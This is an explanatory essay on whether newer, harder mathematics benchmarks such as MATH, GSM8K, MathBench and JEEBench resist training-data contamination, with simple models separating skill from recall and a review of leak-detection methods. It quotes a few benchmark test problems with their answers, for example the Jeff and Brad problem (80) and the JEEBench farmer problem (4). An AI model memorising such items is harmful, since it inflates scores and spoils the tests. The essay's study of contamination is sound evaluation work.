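# Do newer and harder mathematics benchmarks resist contamination, and what do lower scores on them show?

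## Four mathematics benchmarks and what contamination means

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Researchers give the problems to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and compare its share of right answers with that of other models. The comparison only works if the problems were not in the model's training text. Schools keep exam papers secret until the day of the exam for a similar reason, but most benchmark problems are on the public web, where developers get much of their training text.

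Contamination is the presence in a model's training data of test problems, their solutions or close variants of them. It may explain why language models score lower on newer and harder mathematics tests than on older ones such as GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The older tests may have leaked into training data, making their scores too high, or the newer tests may simply require more mathematics. GSM8K, MATH, MathBench and JEEBench are useful for examining these explanations because they differ in both age and difficulty, and the newer tests are not always harder.

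### The four benchmarks

OpenAI released GSM8K in October 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) describes its roughly 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one, Jeff and Brad split $100 so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the model must find Jeff's share, which is $80. A model can write out its working, but only the final number counts towards the score.

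The GSM8K team paid contractors to write the problems instead of scraping them. The problems were not necessarily all written from scratch, because the contractors also received seed questions generated by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which they could use unchanged, alter or ignore. Still, GSM8K was a new set of problems when it was released.

MATH is harder than GSM8K and seven months older. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced it in March 2021, with 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems from American high-school competitions. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. In one short problem, Tom has six marbles. Three are yellow and look exactly alike, and the others are red, green and blue. The model must find how many different pairs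 he can pick. The answer is 7, because there is one all-yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program checks whether it exactly matches the reference answer after standardising notation, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer.

To get a rough idea of how hard the problems were, the MATH team gave 20 test problems to a handful of university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

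JEEBench comes from JEE Advanced, the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which selects about 5% of candidates. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) collected 515 questions from the 2016 to 2023 exams, excluding the roughly 40% with diagrams. More than half of the questions are science (123 physics and 156 chemistry), although surveys classify JEEBench as a mathematics benchmark. Comparisons with GSM8K or MATH should therefore use the score on the 236 mathematics questions, not the total score.

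In one of the mathematics questions, a farmer has a triangular field with corners at (0,0), (1,1) and (2,0). A neighbour takes exactly 30% of the field, the strip between the side from (0,0) to (1,1) and the curve $y = x^n$, where $n > 1$. The task is to find $n$. The field has area 1 and the strip has area $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{n+1}$. Setting the strip's area equal to 0.3 gives $n = 4$.

The answer formats follow the exam. Of the 236 mathematics questions, 53 have a single correct option, 85 may have several, 37 require a whole number and 61 require a decimal. A decimal answer counts if it is within 0.01 of the right one. On questions with several correct options, a model that picks only some of them earns a quarter of a mark for each, but picking any wrong option reduces its score for the question to zero.

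MathBench is the most recent of the four. *MathBench* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a test in Chinese and English with five stages, from basic arithmetic to college mathematics, and includes both applied problems and theory questions. According to the project's README file, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *MathBench* (2024), the team released the applied problems on 26 January 2024 and the full set of 3,709 questions on 14 March. Some questions call for a written answer and others are multiple choice. For the multiple-choice questions, the team prefers circular evaluation, in which the model answers the same question several times with the options in a different order and gets credit only if it is right every time.

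Circular evaluation guards against guessing, but only weakly against contamination. Suppose a question asks for the remainder when 17 is divided by 5 and offers (A) 1, (B) 2, (C) 3 and (D) 4. A model that guesses at random is right one time in four, but if it has to be right in four separate orderings of the options, it succeeds one time in 256. A model that has only learned to answer "B" to this question also fails, but one that has learned that the answer is 2 still passes.

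The README also recommends the theory questions as a way to tell mastery from memorized answers. That seems doubtful, because questions about definitions are among the easiest to answer from memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a test item that asks for the name of a logical fallacy.

MathBench's README gives the total number of questions, the stages and the languages, but not how many questions were newly written or how many were borrowed. The benchmark was released in 2024, but its 3,709 questions can't all be assumed to date from that year, because the release date gives only the latest date they could have become public.

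### How test problems get into training data

The simplest route to contamination is web scraping. Developers collect training data from web pages, and the problems in MATH and JEEBench were online before the benchmarks existed. Many MATH problems are available from a single public section of the Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The JEEBench questions come from public archives of the exam, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that other sites post JEE questions with solutions. They add that any benchmark built from competitive exams, including MATH, has the same weakness. GSM8K's problems were not online until OpenAI posted the full dataset, including solutions, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

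Popular problems also get copied. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) describes a dataset of 6,469 competition problems from the Art of Problem Solving, with 14,223 solutions that participants had contributed over the years. Other benchmarks reuse problems too. According to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), some of the 488 problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition statements in languages that proof-checking software can read, come from the test set of MATH. A developer who deleted the MATH dataset from a training corpus would still have the forum threads, and possibly the miniF2F versions.

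Test problems can also reach a model by a third route, through other models. Developers now train models partly on text that earlier models produced, so if an earlier model was exposed to a test problem, a rewritten version can reach the later one. Filters that look for exact matches do little to prevent this. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, list what such filters may miss: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of a problem, another model's output and synthetic variants.

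Training on a benchmark's training split is open and intended, and slightly different from contamination. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their models, giving already trained models further training on the 7,500 GSM8K training problems, before testing them on the other 1,000. Hendrycks and colleagues also published practice material alongside MATH, with over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million computer-generated ones. But a score after such practice means something different from a score without it, and once a training split is on the web, a model can be trained on it without its developer choosing to do so.

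### Copies, near-duplicates and practice

If the training data contain the Jeff and Brad problem word for word with the answer 80, that is a verbatim copy. A problem in which Ana and Luis divide 100 dollars and Ana gets four times as much is a near-duplicate, and so is a version in which the sum is 150 dollars and the answer is 120. If the training data contain ten thousand other word problems about sharing, shopping and baking, but none close to this one, the model has had heavy practice on this type of problem.

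Training on problems similar to those in a benchmark can raise a model's score substantially. For *TinyGSM* (2023), researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate word problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions written as Python code. Training on these problems raised the GSM8K test score of a small model, Phi-1.5, from 44.6% to 68.2%.

Nwadike and colleagues follow a usage that counts a benchmark's training examples in a model's pretraining data as a form of contamination, called task contamination. They compare two hypothetical models, one trained on 3 GSM8K-style questions and another trained on 10,000. The first may have to work out the next question step by step, while the second can rely on a familiar pattern. They consider contamination more severe when the pretraining data includes the test items themselves or near-duplicates.

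Practice changes what a score means, but to explain why scores fall on newer tests, it is better to separate practice from contamination, because they affect scores on new problems differently. Suppose someone writes a thousand new problems with exactly the same style and difficulty as GSM8K. If part of a model's score came from leaked answers, the model will lose that part on the new problems. If that part came from practice, the model will keep most of it, because it practised on problems of this type. Only the part that disappears should be called inflation. Readers may still overestimate a practised model's ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but that error comes from inferring too much from a narrow test and doesn't require a leak.

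The border between a near-duplicate and a practice problem is vague. If someone takes a problem about sharing money and changes the names, then the amount, then the ratio, and then adds a third person, at some point it becomes just another practice problem. Exposure, meaning how many of a benchmark's problems appeared in a model's training data and how often, can also range from one copy of one problem to many copies of the whole test set.

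### Three dates

Much confusion about "new" benchmarks comes from mixing up the date a problem first became public, the date the benchmark was released, and the model's training cutoff, after which nothing published is in its training data. Problems are often public long before the benchmark that includes them is released.

| Benchmark | Problems first public | Benchmark released |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Over decades of competitions | March 2021 |
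| GSM8K | With the benchmark | October 2021 |
| JEEBench | Year by year, 2016 to 2023 | May 2023, with the June 2023 exam added later |
| MathBench | By March 2024 at the latest | January to March 2024 |

A model whose training data end in December 2020 could have trained on the problems in MATH. The dataset was released after that date, but its problems had already been in circulation for years. The model could also have trained on JEEBench's questions from 2016 to 2020, even though JEEBench is newer than MATH.

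A copy of a problem in the training data can be ruled out only if the problem first became public after the model's training cutoff. Some JEEBench problems meet this condition for at least one model. The organisers released the 2023 exam on 4 June 2023, and Arora and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 from March of that year, so they could treat the 2023 questions as uncontaminated. But a new exam question may closely resemble an old one, so the dates are weaker evidence against near-duplicates than against copies.

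The release date still matters. A release gathers scattered problems and their answers into one file, which other people then copy, so exposure probably rises for models trained afterwards. This is how GSM8K could be entirely new in 2021 and strongly suspected of contamination a few years later. To counter this, Arora and colleagues propose adding 40 to 50 new questions to JEEBench every year. But Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *SOOHAK* that scraping public competitions and textbooks is still the dominant way to assemble a mathematics benchmark, so a test released this year may well consist of old problems.

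### Newer is one thing, harder another

*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) ranks mathematics tests by difficulty, with GSM8K at the bottom, MATH and JEEBench above it, and tests at undergraduate, olympiad and research level higher up. The harder tests are not always newer. MATH came out before GSM8K, and its problems are older still, so in late 2021 GSM8K was the easier test but had the newer problems.

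Son and colleagues separate difficulty from newness more cleanly by commissioning two sets of new problems. One has 340 problems at graduate level and beyond, and the other has 702 easier problems, ranging from high-school olympiads to early graduate courses. The two sets are about equally new.

A benchmark's difficulty is hard to measure. Arora and colleagues support their claim that JEEBench is harder than MATH partly by citing GPT-4's scores on 50 questions from each, about 60% on MATH and 20% on JEEBench mathematics. But the lower score could come from harder problems or from fewer leaked ones. Human results, such as those of the students who tried MATH, are better evidence of difficulty because they do not depend on what was in a model's training data.

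There is a clear reason to believe that newer tests are less contaminated if their problems were written after the model's training cutoff, but much less reason if only the benchmark is new.

The other claim, that harder tests are less contaminated, has only weak support. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* reports fewer posted solutions for the hardest olympiads, probably because few approaches work. Fewer solutions might mean less exposure, but one is enough to leak an answer, and the answer to a hard problem is often no longer than the answer to an easy one. The answer to the farmer problem, 4, is as easy to memorize as the answer to Jeff's, 80. Scoring would not detect the memorization because it checks only the final answer, which Cobbe and colleagues concede that flawed reasoning sometimes gets right. A leaked answer also raises the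 score more on a hard problem, which the model would otherwise get wrong, than on an easy one that it would have solved anyway.

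## Why scores fall on newer and harder tests: two explanations

When Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH in March 2021, their best model, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, got 6.9% of the test problems right. Scores on GSM8K were much higher even when it was new. OpenAI's system scored 55% on a test drawn from it, and a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same problems. Models were much stronger by the time JEEBench came out in 2023, but Arora and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored only 21.2% on its mathematics questions, or 28.0% when asked to work step by step.

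Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, averaged 63.0% on MathBench's applied problems, according to Ecosyste.ms's copy of the project's README. At launch, Anthropic reported that the model scored 95.0% on GSM8K and 60.1% on MATH.

The latest figures come from third-party trackers and are less certain. CodeSOTA, a leaderboard site, lists DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 95.9% in an entry dated March 2026, apparently on a 500-problem sample of MATH. Wizwand, a similar site, lists best scores of 84% on MathBench's high-school stage and 78% on its college stage.

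| Date | Benchmark | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | MATH | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9% |
| October 2021 | GSM8K | OpenAI's system at release | 55% |
| May 2023 | JEEBench, mathematics only | GPT-4 | 21.2% (28.0% step by step) |
| March 2024 | GSM8K | Claude 3 Opus | 95.0% |
| March 2024 | MATH | Claude 3 Opus | 60.1% |
| 2024 | MathBench, applied problems | Claude 3 Opus | 63.0% |
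| Listed March 2026 | MATH (sample) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 95.9% |
| Undated listing | MathBench, college stage | Best listed | 78% |

Every model in the table is old by now, so these figures don't show what current models can do. The testers also used different prompts and scoring rules, so small differences between rows mean little.

The three rows for Claude 3 Opus are the most useful because they compare the same model across tests. GSM8K's problems are years newer than MATH's, but the model scored 35 points higher on them. MathBench came out about three years after MATH, and the model did slightly better on it, though MathBench's average includes basic arithmetic and so isn't fairly comparable to a score on MATH's competition problems. Scores therefore fall when newer tests are also harder, not simply because the tests are newer.

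New mathematics benchmarks are usually harder than older ones because a new test is of little use if models already pass it. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* describes how researchers have kept raising the difficulty of mathematics tests as models have improved. A typical new benchmark is therefore both harder than the one it replaces and less likely to have appeared in models' training data, and either difference could explain a lower score.

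### The case that newer and harder tests are cleaner

A problem posted last month has had far less chance to get into a training corpus than one posted ten years ago. Older problems have also had more time to be copied into forums, other datasets and lists of worked examples, and each copy is another way for the problem to enter a model's training data.

There is some evidence for this. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, reproduce earlier measurements in which contamination of common benchmarks rose between 2020 and 2023. But they argue that being new protects a benchmark only briefly, because people quickly copy it into repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, and developers keep updating their training data. Even a benchmark with restricted access can reach a model indirectly, for instance through another model's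 output.

MathBench may therefore be clean for a model trained in 2023 and contaminated for one trained in 2026. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that larger models can memorize more text word for word, so a problem may appear more often in a later model's training data, and the model may also memorize more of it.

The case for hard tests is different, and weaker. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while hard items are written by specialists in controlled settings and circulate in fewer copies. If they are right, contamination makes the easy items uninformative first, and whatever we can still learn about a model from its score comes increasingly from the hard items.

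Their paper includes a formal model, and it is worth looking at what the model does for this claim. Each test item has a power to tell models apart, $d$, which depends on the item's difficulty $\theta$, the capability of the best current models $c$, and the item's exposure $z$, a number from 0 to 1:

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)(1 - z)$$

The function $\phi$ is largest when difficulty matches capability. An item that every model solves can't separate them, and neither can an item that every model fails. Exposure then reduces whatever power is left. An item pitched exactly right but with $z = 0.9$ keeps only a tenth of its power. (Esposito and Zhang use $z$ broadly. It also covers developers who tune a model to a test's format or scoring rule.)

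This formula does not connect $z$ to $\theta$, so a hard item can have an exposure of 0.9 and an easy one an exposure of zero. Esposito and Zhang make exposure depend on how openly a benchmark's owners publish the items, which is unrelated to how hard the items are. Their claim that hard items are less contaminated does not follow from the formula, and they offer no contamination data for it.

On a platform that hires professionals to write and grade material for AI developers, people doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium over their usual pay that was about 28 percentage points higher than the premium for the easiest quarter. This is decent evidence that people who can write hard problems are scarce, but not that their problems stay out of training data. The scarcity may even make contamination more likely, because if hard problems are expensive to replace, a benchmark's owners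 have a reason to keep using them after they leak, and other researchers have a reason to borrow from public exams instead of commissioning new problems.

The argument fails for JEE Advanced because secrecy protects an exam's problems only until they are published. Specialists write the exam and keep it secret until candidates sit it. Afterwards, the organisers publish it and other sites post solutions. An unpublished easy problem is less likely to be contaminated than a published hard one.

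Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so it matters less that hard problems tend to have longer solutions, with more text to memorize.

Newer and harder benchmarks resist contamination only if their problems were written after a model's training data was collected or have been kept private. Some commissioned benchmarks are both hard and well guarded, but their difficulty doesn't prevent contamination.

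### The case that harder tests need harder skills

Even a model with no memory of any test would do worse on harder ones, because long problems give it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 98% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer. Its chance of solving a problem with $n$ steps is $0.98^n$. That is 92% for a 4-step problem and 45% for a 40-step problem, even though the model is equally reliable at each step.

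Real models are less fragile than this calculation implies, since a model that checks its work can catch a wrong step. The calculation also treats all steps as equally hard, but a step in a competition solution is often harder to find than a step in a word problem. Still, it shows how a small, constant error rate can produce a large fall in scores.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-2's accuracy on MATH fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out a full solution before answering. They suggested that one wrong line led to others. Two years later, stronger models had become better at using their own working, and solving problems step by step raised GPT-4's score on JEEBench mathematics by nearly 7 points.

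That change affects how to read the history of MATH. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from the models they had tested and estimated that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters, far more than anyone could build, to reach 40%. Three years later, Claude 3 Opus passed 60%. The extrapolation assumed that models would grow while everything else stayed the same, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expected that progress would need new methods. The jump is about what one would expect if new methods arrived, so it isn't enough to show that the test leaked, though it doesn't rule out a leak.

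Harder tests also require more knowledge. Most MATH problems can't be solved by applying school methods directly, so a solver needs the tricks and heuristics of competition mathematics. JEEBench requires calculus, and a model that can't set up an integral can't solve the farmer problem, even if it makes no arithmetic mistakes. Arora and colleagues found that GPT-4 often failed to recall the relevant concept, failed to turn a concept into the right equations, or made mistakes in the algebra. One would expect these failures from a model working at the limit of its ability. However, they come from questions GPT-4 got wrong, and any questions whose answers had leaked would be among those it got right.

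The scoring is often stricter as well, which lowers scores without any change in the mathematics. On a JEEBench question with several correct options out of four, a model guessing at random has a 1 in 15 chance of full marks, compared with 1 in 4 on an ordinary multiple-choice question. MathBench's circular evaluation, which requires the correct choice in all four orderings of the options, is stricter still for an unreliable model. A model that chooses correctly 80% of the time would pass all four only 41% of the time if its choices were independent. They won't be fully independent, so the actual figure lies between 41% and 80%.

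Sometimes a score falls for reasons that have even less to do with mathematics. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, which consists of the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH's test set, gives no points to an answer that lacks the required last line. Epoch AI ran three scoring programs on the answers. One compares text after tidying the notation, another uses algebra software that can recognise 5/2 and 2.5 as the same number, and the third asks a language model whether the answers match. One program can mark an answer wrong that another would mark right. Errors in the reference answers also lower scores.

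Easier tests can also be scored strictly. GSM8K requires an exact number, which is harder to guess than the right option out of four. Anyone comparing benchmarks has to check whether differences in answer format raise or lower the scores.

The best evidence for the difficulty explanation is that people also do worse on the harder tests. One of the university students who tried MATH missed more than half of the problems, which would be surprising on GSM8K, and leaks can't explain the difference. The human samples are tiny, and the gap for models may not be the same size as the gap for people, but these results show that part of the fall in scores would occur without any contamination.

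### Splitting a score into skill and recall

Both explanations can be true at once, and a simple formula shows how they combine. Let $s$ be the share of problems that a model can solve without having seen them. Let $x$ be the chance that a problem it cannot solve was in its training data and that the model recalls the answer. Then

$$\text{observed accuracy} = s + x(1 - s)$$

The second term is the inflation. Practice on similar problems raises $s$, and a leak raises $x$. As a simplification, the formula assumes that exposure never turns a right answer into a wrong one, though it sometimes does.

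Suppose a hypothetical model scores 92% on an old, easy test and 45% on a new, hard one. If neither test leaked, the whole 47-point gap comes from difficulty. Now suppose only the easy test leaked, and the model could solve 60% of it and recalled the answers to 80% of the rest. It would still score $0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 0.92$, but 32 points of the gap would come from recalled answers and only 15 from difficulty.

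Other splits fit the same two scores:

| | Easy test: $s$ | Easy test: $x$ | Hard test: $s$ | Hard test: $x$ | Gap due to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 92% | 0 | 45% | 0 | 47 points |
| Easy test leaked | 60% | 0.80 | 45% | 0 | 15 points |
| Easy test leaked badly | 45% | 0.85 | 45% | 0 | 0 points |
| Hard test leaked | 92% | 0 | 30% | 0.21 | 62 points |

The observed gap is 47 points in every row. Two scores can't determine four unknowns, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from contamination and how much from difficulty. In the last row the leak is on the hard test, so contamination makes the gap look smaller than it is. Contamination can hide part of the difference between old and new tests, though people who discuss it usually assume that it exaggerates the difference.

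Whether that happens depends on headroom, the share of problems that a model could not solve without exposure ($1 - s$ in the formula). If $x$ is 0.5 and the model can already solve 90% of a test, the leak adds 5 points, because recall only helps with the remaining 10%. If the model can solve 30%, the same leak adds 35 points and raises the score to 65%.

This weakens the argument for using hard tests because they leak less. The model in this example has seven times as much headroom on the hard test as on the easy one (70% against 10%), so a leak raises both scores equally if $x$ is a seventh as large on the hard test. With $x = 0.7$ on the easy test and $x = 0.1$ on the hard one, both scores rise by 7 points. Leaks raise the hard test's score by less only if exposure falls by a larger factor than headroom grows, and nobody who makes the argument in the sources discussed here has shown that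 it does.

The chance $x$ also applies only to the problems that the model can't solve, and these may not be typical. A notoriously difficult competition problem can attract far more discussion than the routine ones in the same competition. So even if an estimated 20% of a benchmark appears in the training data, the share could be much higher or lower among the problems where recall would make a difference.

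In the formula, $s$ can't be negative, so the observed score can't be smaller than $x$, and a low score limits how much the model could have recalled. GPT-2's 6.9% on MATH means that it recalled answers to at most 6.9% of the problems it couldn't solve. GPT-4's 28.0% on JEEBench mathematics means that $x$ was at most 0.28. The JEEBench questions came from public exams going back to 2016, and many had solutions online, so evidently a model doesn't always remember a solution that is on the web.

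An experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues suggests one reason. They gave a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion parameters the reference solution to each MATH problem, with only the final answer removed, and it still got only about 40% right. Even a perfect memory of the working would not have been enough for this model, because it often couldn't take the last step. Later models are much better at this, so a half-remembered solution could help them more.

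High scores set no useful ceiling of this kind. A model that scores 95% might have solved everything it got right, or recalled much of it. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate estimate of $s$, for instance from new problems of the same difficulty, such as those in GSM1k, which was written to match GSM8K.

### Difficulty gradients within one benchmark

Another way to separate the two explanations is to compare scores on easy and hard problems in the same benchmark. The problems came out on the same day, so the benchmark's age can't explain a difference in scores.

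MATH's five difficulty levels follow ratings from the Art of Problem Solving. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and problems from the AIME, an invitational exam for strong high-school students, are level 5. GPT-2 scored around 15% on level 1 and around 4% on level 5. This comparison isn't circular, because the ratings reflect difficulty for people and weren't derived from the models' results.

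The levels are relative to each subject, however. Across subjects, prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus, but the same GPT-2 model scored 8.3% on prealgebra, 8.8% on precalculus and 4.8% on number theory. At such low scores, a few lucky answers can change the order. Even so, difficulty for a model is not quite the same as difficulty for a person.

MathBench provides a longer gradient, from arithmetic to college mathematics. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the README gives these scores on the applied problems, in per cent:

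| Model | Arithmetic | Primary | Middle | High | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.7 | 72.3 | 27.3 | 18.3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 76.0 | 82.3 | 59.0 | 41.3 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 82.7 | 89.3 | 59.0 | 39.3 | 29.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 42.7 | 43.7 |

Scores generally fall from one stage to the next, and all four models do far worse on college problems than on primary-school ones. There are two exceptions to the trend. All four models do at least about as well on primary problems as on arithmetic, and Claude 3 Opus does slightly better on college problems than on high-school ones.

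The sharp drop between primary and middle school may not come only from harder mathematics. GPT-3.5 Turbo falls 45 points there, from 72.3% to 27.3%, which is more than it loses over all the later stages together. MathBench mixes written answers with multiple-choice questions, and under circular evaluation a model must choose correctly in all four orderings of the options to get a multiple-choice question right. If the switch to multiple choice comes at middle school, as the shape of the results suggests, the scoring gets stricter at the same point. A model that chose correctly 72.3% of the time, independently in each ordering, would pass all four 27.3% of the time. The exact match with GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores is a coincidence, and its choices are surely not independent, but stricter scoring could explain most of the drop. The fall from middle school to college, which is 14 to 30 points for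 the three stronger models, is safer evidence if the format stays the same there.

Could contamination produce these gradients? It depends on whether the leak was even. Take an easy set of problems and a hard one with the same $x$, and subtract one score from the other:

$$\text{observed gap} = (1 - x)(s_{\text{easy}} - s_{\text{hard}})$$

An even leak shrinks the gap between scores on easy and hard problems, so even a steep drop in scores understates how much harder the hard problems are. If a model can solve 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones, the real gap is 60 points. With $x = 0.5$ on both, the scores become 95% and 65%, and the gap falls to 30 points.

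The same assumption limits how inflated the scores on easy problems can be. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14.3% on college problems, so $x$ there was at most 0.143. If $x$ was no higher on primary problems, the model could solve at least 67.7% of them unaided, and at most 5 of its 72 points are inflation. For Claude 3 Opus, the limit is about 12 points out of 85, because its higher college score is compatible with more recall.

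A leak can create a difficulty gradient only if easy problems are much more exposed than hard ones. Esposito and Zhang claim that this pattern is typical. If they are right, part of every difficulty gradient may be inflation, an implication they don't discuss. MathBench and MATH can't show whether they are right, because problems with the same release date aren't necessarily equally exposed. MATH's levels draw on different contests with different audiences, and those contests go back decades. A popular problem for 13-year-olds may have hundreds of copies online and an obscure AIME problem only a few, though the reverse is also possible. MathBench's questions may also have been public for different lengths of time before the benchmark collected them.

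But contamination can't plausibly explain all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall from 72.3% to 14.3%. For that to happen, the model would have to be no better at primary-school mathematics than at college mathematics. It would also have to recall the answers to about two-thirds of the primary problems it couldn't solve, and none of the college ones. A model that can solve one in seven college problems can surely solve a larger share of primary ones. Difficulty must therefore account for much of the fall, apart from whatever comes from the change in scoring. The scores are still consistent with a smaller amount of contamination that added about 10 points on the easy stages and less on the hard ones.

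*MathEval*, a benchmark that collects several kinds of mathematics problems, adds questions each year from the latest Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam. Each new paper should be about as hard as the last, so the problems get newer without getting much harder. Exam papers do vary from year to year, and a harder paper could explain a fall of a few points. But it would be hard to attribute a large fall on each new paper to difficulty, just as it is hard to attribute a large fall between two levels of MATH to the benchmark's age.

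Difficulty gradients become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI ran only level 5 of MATH because models had not yet saturated it, while the easier levels were no longer very informative. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score of 95.9% leaves little room for differences between levels. Level 5 makes up about 26% of MATH's test set, and if the sample behind this score has a similar share, the model must have scored at least 84% on level 5 even if all its mistakes were at that level. A very capable model would score near the top at every level, but so would a weaker model if most of the test had leaked.

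## Traces of test problems in training data and in models' answers

Researchers also look for leaks directly, because a score alone can't show whether a test leaked. Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for the test problems. Outsiders rarely have the data, but they can search the web for the problems or check whether the model reproduces ones it should never have been trained on.

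### Searching the training data

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is an early example of a developer disclosing both the benchmark material it found in its training data and the material it had added deliberately. To improve GPT-4's mathematics, OpenAI added part of the training splits of GSM8K and MATH, which made up a tiny share of the training data. It held some examples back, so GPT-4 may or may not have seen any given one. The model scored 92.0% on GSM8K, which OpenAI advised readers to interpret as somewhere between the score of a model without special preparation and that of a model tuned to the benchmark.

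Those examples only gave the model practice. OpenAI also searched the training data for leaked GSM8K test problems. It removed spaces and symbols from the text, picked three 50-character strings at random from each test problem, and counted a match if any of the three appeared in the training data. By this measure, about 1% of the test problems overlapped with the training data. If the search missed nothing, leaked copies added at most about 1 point to the 92.0%. OpenAI published no such figure for MATH.

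If a copy of a 200-character problem differs from the original by one character in the middle, a search like this misses it only about 4% of the time, because all three random 50-character strings would have to include that character, and each has about a 1 in 3 chance of doing so. But if someone rewrites the problem with new names and amounts, so that no 50 characters in a row stay the same, the search finds nothing. It can also raise false alarms, because it compared only the questions, and a page with the question may not have the answer. OpenAI also didn't check the much smaller set of data that it used in the last stage of training.

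### Searching the web

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, took 272 upper-undergraduate and early graduate proof problems from textbooks and qualifying exams and reworded each one by hand. They then used o3-deep-research, an OpenAI model, to search the web for solutions. It found solutions to 88 problems and none to 126. The team left out the other 58, whose status was unclear.

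Human experts marked proofs by five models on a scale from 0 to 1. The average mark was 0.826 on problems with solutions online and 0.809 on those without. This gap of 0.017 isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.32$). If there were no real difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large about a third of the time. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that contamination isn't a main cause of the scores. They attribute this to the benchmark's design, arguing that the problems need extended reasoning and that the graders penalize proofs assembled from memorized fragments.

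However, the result is compatible with a fair amount of contamination. The significance test treats the 1,070 marks as independent, but they are five models' attempts at the same 214 problems, and different models often fail on the same problems. Given the reported spread of marks, about 0.28, a rough 95% interval for the true gap is −0.02 to 0.05 if the marks are fully independent, and −0.06 to 0.09 if all five marks on a problem rise and fall together. The right interval is somewhere between the two.

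The models also had little headroom, because they already averaged about 0.81. Suppose they recalled solutions to a quarter of the problems that they couldn't otherwise solve. Their average would rise by only about 0.05, which this study could miss. (The marks include partial credit, so the earlier formula for recall applies only loosely.)

The two groups of problems may differ in other ways, such as difficulty. People might post solutions mostly to standard exercises, which are easier, or mostly to problems that students get stuck on. If the problems with online solutions were harder, contamination could raise models' marks on them and still leave no gap between the groups. The gap varied by subject. In combinatorics, marks were 0.19 lower on problems with online solutions, while in abstract algebra, where the groups had 21 and 20 problems, they were almost equal.

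A model may also have seen a solution that a web search failed to find. Many of the problems came from published textbooks, and a developer may have trained on those books or on pages the search missed. If the models had seen both groups of problems equally often, there would be no gap between the groups, however much the exposure helped.

The study gives little support to the idea that difficulty protects a benchmark, because it had no set of easy problems for comparison and the rewording may have helped as much as the difficulty did. Marking whole proofs probably offers some protection, since a model has to reproduce a long argument correctly, whereas the answer to the farmer problem in JEEBench is a single digit. But an easy problem that asks for a proof would have the same protection.

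### Predicting the text of a benchmark

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it tends to give higher probabilities to text that it trained on. Perplexity summarises how well a model predicts a passage of $t$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is 1 if every $p_i$ is 1, and 2 if every $p_i$ is one half.

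In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the perplexity of GSM8K and MATH solutions for 31 models. They also cut each problem and its solution at five points and checked whether each model could produce exactly the next five tokens.

Models can predict some text well just because it is simple, so the team had ChatGPT write three reworded versions of each benchmark and measured how much less accurately the models predicted them. In one example, a model correctly predicted 38.47% of the five-token runs in the original and 21.52% in the reworded text, a relative drop of 44%. The team then subtracted the drop on the test split from the drop on the training split to cancel out any oddities in ChatGPT's wording. On GSM8K, the difference was 35.5 points for Alibaba's Qwen-7B but only 1.0 for Mistral-7B. About half the models appeared to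 have trained on the benchmarks' training splits.

This is mostly evidence of practice, but there was also some evidence of leaked test problems. Qwen-1.8B, a smaller model, got all five runs right on 25 MATH test problems and 223 GSM8K training problems. Xu and colleagues had sampled 3,000 problems from the MATH test set, so if only those 25 leaked, they added less than 1 point to the model's score.

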